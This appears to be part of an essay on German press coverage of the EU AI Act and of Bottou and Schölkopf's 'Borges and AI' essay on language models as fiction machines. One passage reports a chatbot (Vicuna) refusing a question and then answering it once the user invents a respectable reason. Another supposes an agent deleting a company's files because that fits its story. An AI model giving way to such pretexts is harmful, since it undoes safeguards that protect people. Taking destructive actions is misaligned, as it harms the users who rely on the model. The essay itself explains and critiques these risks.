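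Ehle and Kreß warned, as Glauner and Huber had, that companies whose products already need certification could now face double regulation. The article is more useful on this point than most of the debate. They urged trade associations to press for more AI expertise at the certification bodies, so that a shortage of inspectors would not hold up new products. They also feared that some providers might leave the EU market or keep their riskier products out of it, which would hurt European firms that wanted to use them. For companies worried about copyright, they suggested training a model on the firm's own data or trying open-source models, most of which they expected the law to exempt. Most of this advice is sober, though lawyers who advise technology companies have an interest in telling them to prepare early.

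The FAZ expected the AI Act to pass partly because of fears that the Parliament to be elected in June 2024 might scale the regulation back.

None of these FAZ authors wanted a stricter law overall, although Hahn and the two professors wanted firm limits on surveillance. An article of 9 January 2023 by the criminal law professor Eric Hilgendorf and others comes closest to a more cautious view. *Regulierung von Large Language Models in DSA und AIA-E*, a legal analysis, cites it for the worry that language models could cause liability problems and break copyright, criminal or data protection law. People can have that worry and still think existing laws are enough. Bareis and Privitera argued elsewhere for stricter rules.

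The views of the FAZ's own journalists on the Act are harder to determine. Hendrik Kafsack, an economics correspondent in Brussels, reported on the deal on 9 December in *Strikte EU-Auflagen für ChatGPT-Basismodell* ("Strict EU requirements for ChatGPT's foundation model"). Verch relies on this report for the fact that Germany and other member states had opposed both strict rules for foundation models and a ban on facial recognition in public. The article is a news report and does not show what Kafsack thought of the outcome. No freely available commentary on the Act by him or by Michael Hanfeld, the FAZ's media editor, has been found.

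### What became of the disputed rules

The code of practice that Hahn had found undefined appeared on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law, so the three governments got their code with binding law behind it. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories, while Meta refused to sign.

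Some of it still needs explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers just one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers have to assign people to own the risks, to support and monitor how they are managed, to oversee the risk management, and to provide assurance that it works.

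The threshold that Hahn and the KI Bundesverband questioned is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, though the Commission can change it when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

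The rules for high-risk systems changed more. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new dates below come from the Commission, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which reports a Commission announcement.

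| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

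Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU only bought itself time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. That is largely true for employers and banks, because a 16-month delay does not make their duties any lighter. For makers of machines, the change may be more than a delay, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) also amends the EU's separate laws on machinery and civil aviation. Glauner and Huber had wanted Europe to rely on sector laws of this kind.

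## Essays on what language models are

Ten days after the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the FAZ printed a long essay by two AI researchers on what language models are. In *Borges und die Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Borges and Artificial Intelligence"), Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) compare a language model to a machine that writes fiction. They take their images from Jorge Luis Borges, the Argentine writer of short stories about labyrinths and infinite libraries. The essay ran on page 18 under the heading D:ECONOMY, not in the feuilleton, the paper's culture section, where one would expect such an essay.

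The essay is a guest contribution by Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung describes Bottou as a computer scientist who had worked in Meta's AI research department since 2015, and Schölkopf as head of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. An English version, *Borges and AI* (2023), had come out in September. Bottou and Schölkopf had begun work on it in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, because Bottou was troubled that people confused the real technology with "the AI of our dreams or nightmares".

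### A machine that writes on a tape

Bottou and Schölkopf begin by complaining that science fiction dominates how people picture AI. This is only partly true of the general public. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected people's own metaphors for AI, including a genie from Aladdin, a magical library and a bonsai tree that a person has to prune.

Bottou and Schölkopf take their first image from Borges's *The Garden of Forking Paths* (1941), in which Ts'ui Pên has written a novel where everything that could happen does happen. When a stranger knocks at Fang's door, Fang kills him, he kills Fang, both live, and both die, and each outcome leads to further stories. Bottou and Schölkopf ask the reader to imagine a similar collection of every text that a person could read and more or less understand, including those nobody has written yet. They then imagine a machine that starts with a few words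 on a paper tape, picks at random one place in the collection where these words occur, copies the next word onto the tape, and repeats the process with the longer text. They call this a perfect language model. Turning it into a chatbot only requires a special sign to mark when the user takes over the tape.

Suppose the tape begins "The last train from Tübingen to Stuttgart leaves at", and 1,000 passages in the collection contain these words. The next word is "eleven" in 500 of them, "midnight" in 300 and "ten" in 200. The machine then prints "eleven" with a probability of one half. If it does, only those 500 passages still match the text. If 100 of them continue with "thirty", the probability of "eleven thirty" is 1/2 × 1/5, or one in ten. Each word rules out most of the possible stories and makes new ones possible. The machine prints "eleven" because many people would write that about a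 last train, not because it has checked a timetable. If the user had first typed that this was a ghost story, "midnight" would have been more likely.

A computer can't store an infinite collection, but it can't store all the digits of π either, and it can still calculate as many as anyone needs. Bottou and Schölkopf think a real model manages something similar because texts are related to one another. They draw on the linguist Zellig Harris, who held that a small number of basic forms and clearly defined transformations could generate every sentence. A transformation can be as simple as swapping one word, or it can change the tense, the tone or the person speaking. If a text contains a question about the capital of France followed by the answer Paris, changing France to Italy means the answer has to change too. In their account, training consists of finding such patterns in a large body of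 text and storing them in a neural network, which then estimates the next word. Training speeds up as it goes, because once two sentences are known to be similar, their neighbours are more likely to be similar too.

This is an interpretation, and they admit that nobody fully understands how the networks encode all this, but their main claim doesn't depend on it. In the English version they write, "Neither truth nor intention matters to the operation of the machine, only narrative necessity." Juliet may be the heroine of a play or a neighbour with a cat, depending on what is already on the tape. The machine uses claims from its training data, not all of them true, and fills the gaps with inventions, some of which are right. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a malfunction, when a model makes up a book title by the same process that produces a correct one. They prefer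 "confabulation", the psychological term for the false memories people produce to fill gaps.

### Librarians and purifiers

Bottou and Schölkopf use *The Library of Babel* (1941) to describe the users. Its librarians live among endless hexagonal rooms of mostly unreadable books. The library must contain a true catalogue, but it also contains thousands of false ones, with nothing on the shelves to show which is true. Many librarians rush off to find their Vindication, a book that would justify everything they have done.

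A chatbot makes this search much easier, but the search is still futile. If the user writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student, a mediocre student's answer is the plausible continuation. If the user wonders aloud whether the machine has feelings, the model can draw on plenty of science fiction in its training data. In the train example, a user who snaps that eleven is wrong will probably get an apology and a new time, which may also be wrong. Because a chatbot's answers depend on the user's prompts in this way, its statements about its own inner life are poor evidence of what that inner life is like, or whether it exists.

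*The Infinite Index* had already made the Babel comparison in December 2022. It described generative models as a search engine for Borges's library and traced the idea back to Kurd Laßwitz, a German science fiction writer. Laßwitz had published a newspaper story about a library of every possible book of a million characters. With 30 different characters, the library would hold 30 to the power of a million books, nearly all gibberish. A language model's real achievement is to leave out the gibberish, so the garden is a better image of how it works, although the library better describes how people behave when they use it.

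Borges's library also has Purifiers, who throw out the books they consider worthless. Bottou and Schölkopf see two groups in this role. Some people think certain ideas are too vile to appear even in fiction. Many more want a dependable product, such as a travel agent that does not send customers to resorts that exist only in novels. Both groups train the model further on approved dialogues, or have people rate its answers and then make the preferred ones more likely. Users get round this training by telling a better story. In the FAZ's example, a chatbot refuses an improper question, then answers it once the user invents a respectable reason for asking. The FAZ does not name the chatbot, but the English version identifies it as Vicuna, a small open model. The example is therefore weak evidence about the better-protected commercial systems that most readers would have had in mind.

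Bottou and Schölkopf's most political point is that if such tricks always work, companies may want to monitor conversations and steer them while they happen. Once nearly everyone thinks with the help of language models, they argue, whoever controls what the models write has power over what people think. The worry is serious, although Bottou's employer also had something to gain from scepticism about strict controls on models. Still, the argument hardly promotes the industry, since it denies that the product is an all-knowing intelligence.

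Bottou and Schölkopf give one sentence to loss of control over the machines, the fear that opens the FAZ's report on the pause letter. They write that some people fear the fiction machine as an omniscient AI, but that the darker temptation is to let it do our thinking. The English version is blunter and includes two remarks missing from the FAZ text: the feared AI "may outlive us", and the chatter of language models could drive people as mad as the librarians.

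### Where the comparison stops working

These models are trained on actual fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examines what novels in the training data contributed to BERT, an early language model. The full model was better than one trained without novels at predicting words such as "eyes", "know" and "want", and forms like "couldn't", which occurred only in dialogue in the test texts. But Bottou and Schölkopf's claim is about how language models work, and it would also hold for a model trained without novels.

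Bottou (2024), in the conference talk *The Fiction Machine*, calls the machine "an idealized model of modern AI systems", but the idealisation hides the role of training data. An infinite collection has no simple counts like the 500 in 1,000 above, so some texts have to weigh more than others, and a real model gets these weights from its training data. Roberto Simanowski gives an example in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. GPT-3 had been trained mainly on American text, and its summary of an Australian bill for stricter gun laws included a warning about losing the right to self-defence, which went against the spirit of the bill. Real models also fall short of the ideal one as storytellers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) set out a method for judging very short stories in Spanish and found that the AI systems it tested lacked innovation and relied on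 their training data.

Tools make a bigger difference. A current chatbot can answer the question about the last train by writing a request to a timetable service. Software looks up the time and adds it to the text, and the only sensible continuation is to repeat it. The machine is still continuing a text, but part of that text now comes from the timetable service. Bottou and Schölkopf partly anticipated this when they suggested building duller "verification machines" to check stories against train timetables, though they left open whether anyone could combine the two kinds of machine.

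Developers have also changed what they train models for. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained partly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that software could check. Such a model can favor a continuation because similar steps led to correct answers in training, whether or not a person would have written it. "Narrative necessity" therefore explains at best part of what the model writes.

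The essay passes quickly over older fears about AI. Its English version mentions the "paperclip apocalypse", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world to make them. The scenario doesn't require feelings or rebellion, only a very capable system with the wrong aim. The reply that a language model has no intentions is reasonable for a model that only produces text, but much weaker for an agent, a model whose commands other software carries out. If an agent deletes a company's files because that fits the story it is generating, the company still loses them. Bottou and Schölkopf recognise this danger, since they mention a military system that fires real missiles at imaginary threats, but they use it to explain why customers want tamer models, not as a reason to take the old fears more seriously.

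Bottou and Schölkopf take a different direction in their later article *The Fiction Machine* (2025), which shares its title with the talk. They argue that making up stories is a key part of intelligence and that humans are fiction machines too. To understand a battle, a historian has to imagine what would have happened in better weather, or if the general had decided differently. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "fiction machine" is an insult, though historians also consult archives. Bottou, who joined the Flatiron Institute in 2026 according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Leon Bottou, PhD*, still describes the fiction machine as one that cannot be expected to tell the truth.

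### The feuilleton and the 300 million words

In the summer of 2023, the FAZ's media page, which is part of the feuilleton, took up the question of who owns the texts that language models learn from. The web address of one article says that OpenAI allegedly stole 300 million words from the internet for ChatGPT. That number is too low by a factor of a thousand. *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up 'vast amounts'* (Xie and Poritz, 2023) reports that the figure in the lawsuit of 28 June was 300 billion words, and Gizmodo quotes the same figure from the complaint itself. At 100,000 words a book, that is three million books rather than 3,000. The German for "billion" is "Milliarde", so somebody probably wrote "Millionen" instead of "Milliarden". The article is behind the paywall and may well give the right figure.

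The plaintiffs, a group of anonymous individuals, accused OpenAI mainly of breaking privacy laws by secretly collecting personal information along with books, articles and posts. But *Anwendungen von fortgeschrittener Informatik („KI“) im Buchsektor* (George and Hansen 2023), a German position paper for a network of associations with 16,500 authors and translators, cites the FAZ's article as evidence that AI developers had been stealing citizens' works for years. The paper leaves out the FAZ's "soll", which marks an unproven allegation.

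Besides that footnote, George and Hansen point to collections of pirated books that developers had used for training. German copyright law lets companies analyse texts automatically unless the copyright owner objects, but George and Hansen argue that authors have no practical way to object, especially for printed books. They want payment and a free choice for authors, and the immediate shutdown of models that demonstrably rest on copyright violations.

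A Munich court later ruled, in November 2025, that ChatGPT had infringed the copyright in song lyrics, according to the press digest Perlentaucher's *Stichwort ChatGPT*. It also records a Süddeutsche Zeitung report from September 2025 that Anthropic was to pay 500,000 authors 3,000 euros each, or 1.5 billion euros in total. Copyright also complicates the image of the fiction machine, because a model that repeats a real song word for word is copying rather than inventing.

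### Printing presses, electricity and fire

In the June 2023 issue of Blätter, Simanowski complained that the feuilleton, among others, was outdoing itself with historical comparisons for ChatGPT, from the printing press to electricity and even the taming of fire. Schneider (2023) had made a similar complaint in *Die zermalmende Macht des KI-Konformismus*, a guest commentary in the Swiss daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 1 April, expressing amazement at the childish admiration for ChatGPT, above all among journalists. The critics used dramatic language too. The text under Schneider's headline called ChatGPT a Trojan bomb that would devastate culture and science.

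Advocates of caution and people in industry also made grand comparisons. In March the critic Björn Hayer, writing in the Frankfurter Rundschau, welcomed the German Ethics Council's opinion on AI as nothing less than the heritage of the Enlightenment, according to Perlentaucher's *Stichwort Ethikrat*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked the pause letter by imagining the Catholic Church banning the printing press for six months in 1440.

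Simanowski criticizes the genre, not the FAZ in particular. He does cite a January 2014 article from its website, in which the internet commentator Sascha Lobo took back his earlier enthusiasm for the internet. Simanowski mentions it because Lobo was now urging Germans to embrace AI. It is hard to judge whether the charge fits the FAZ's own culture writers, such as the novelist and editor Dietmar Dath, because their articles are behind a paywall.

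Bottou and Schölkopf end by noting that people have likened the new machines to the printing press. They propose the art of storytelling, which is older than writing and cave paintings, as a better comparison. Simanowski's complaint does apply here, since this comparison, which appeared on a business page half a year later, is as grand as any he criticized. It is also better than most, because it follows from an account of how the machine works.

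Simanowski objects to the comparison with the printing press because a press leaves the views in a book to its author, whereas a language model brings the majority view of its training data into every text it writes. He concludes that whoever controls the data also shapes how users think. This is close to Bottou and Schölkopf's worry about the Purifiers, but he thinks the problem begins before anyone purifies anything. His later book *Sprachmaschinen* (2025) applies the same worry to an app that summarises videos, whose users entrust their access to knowledge to something whose principles they neither understand nor control.
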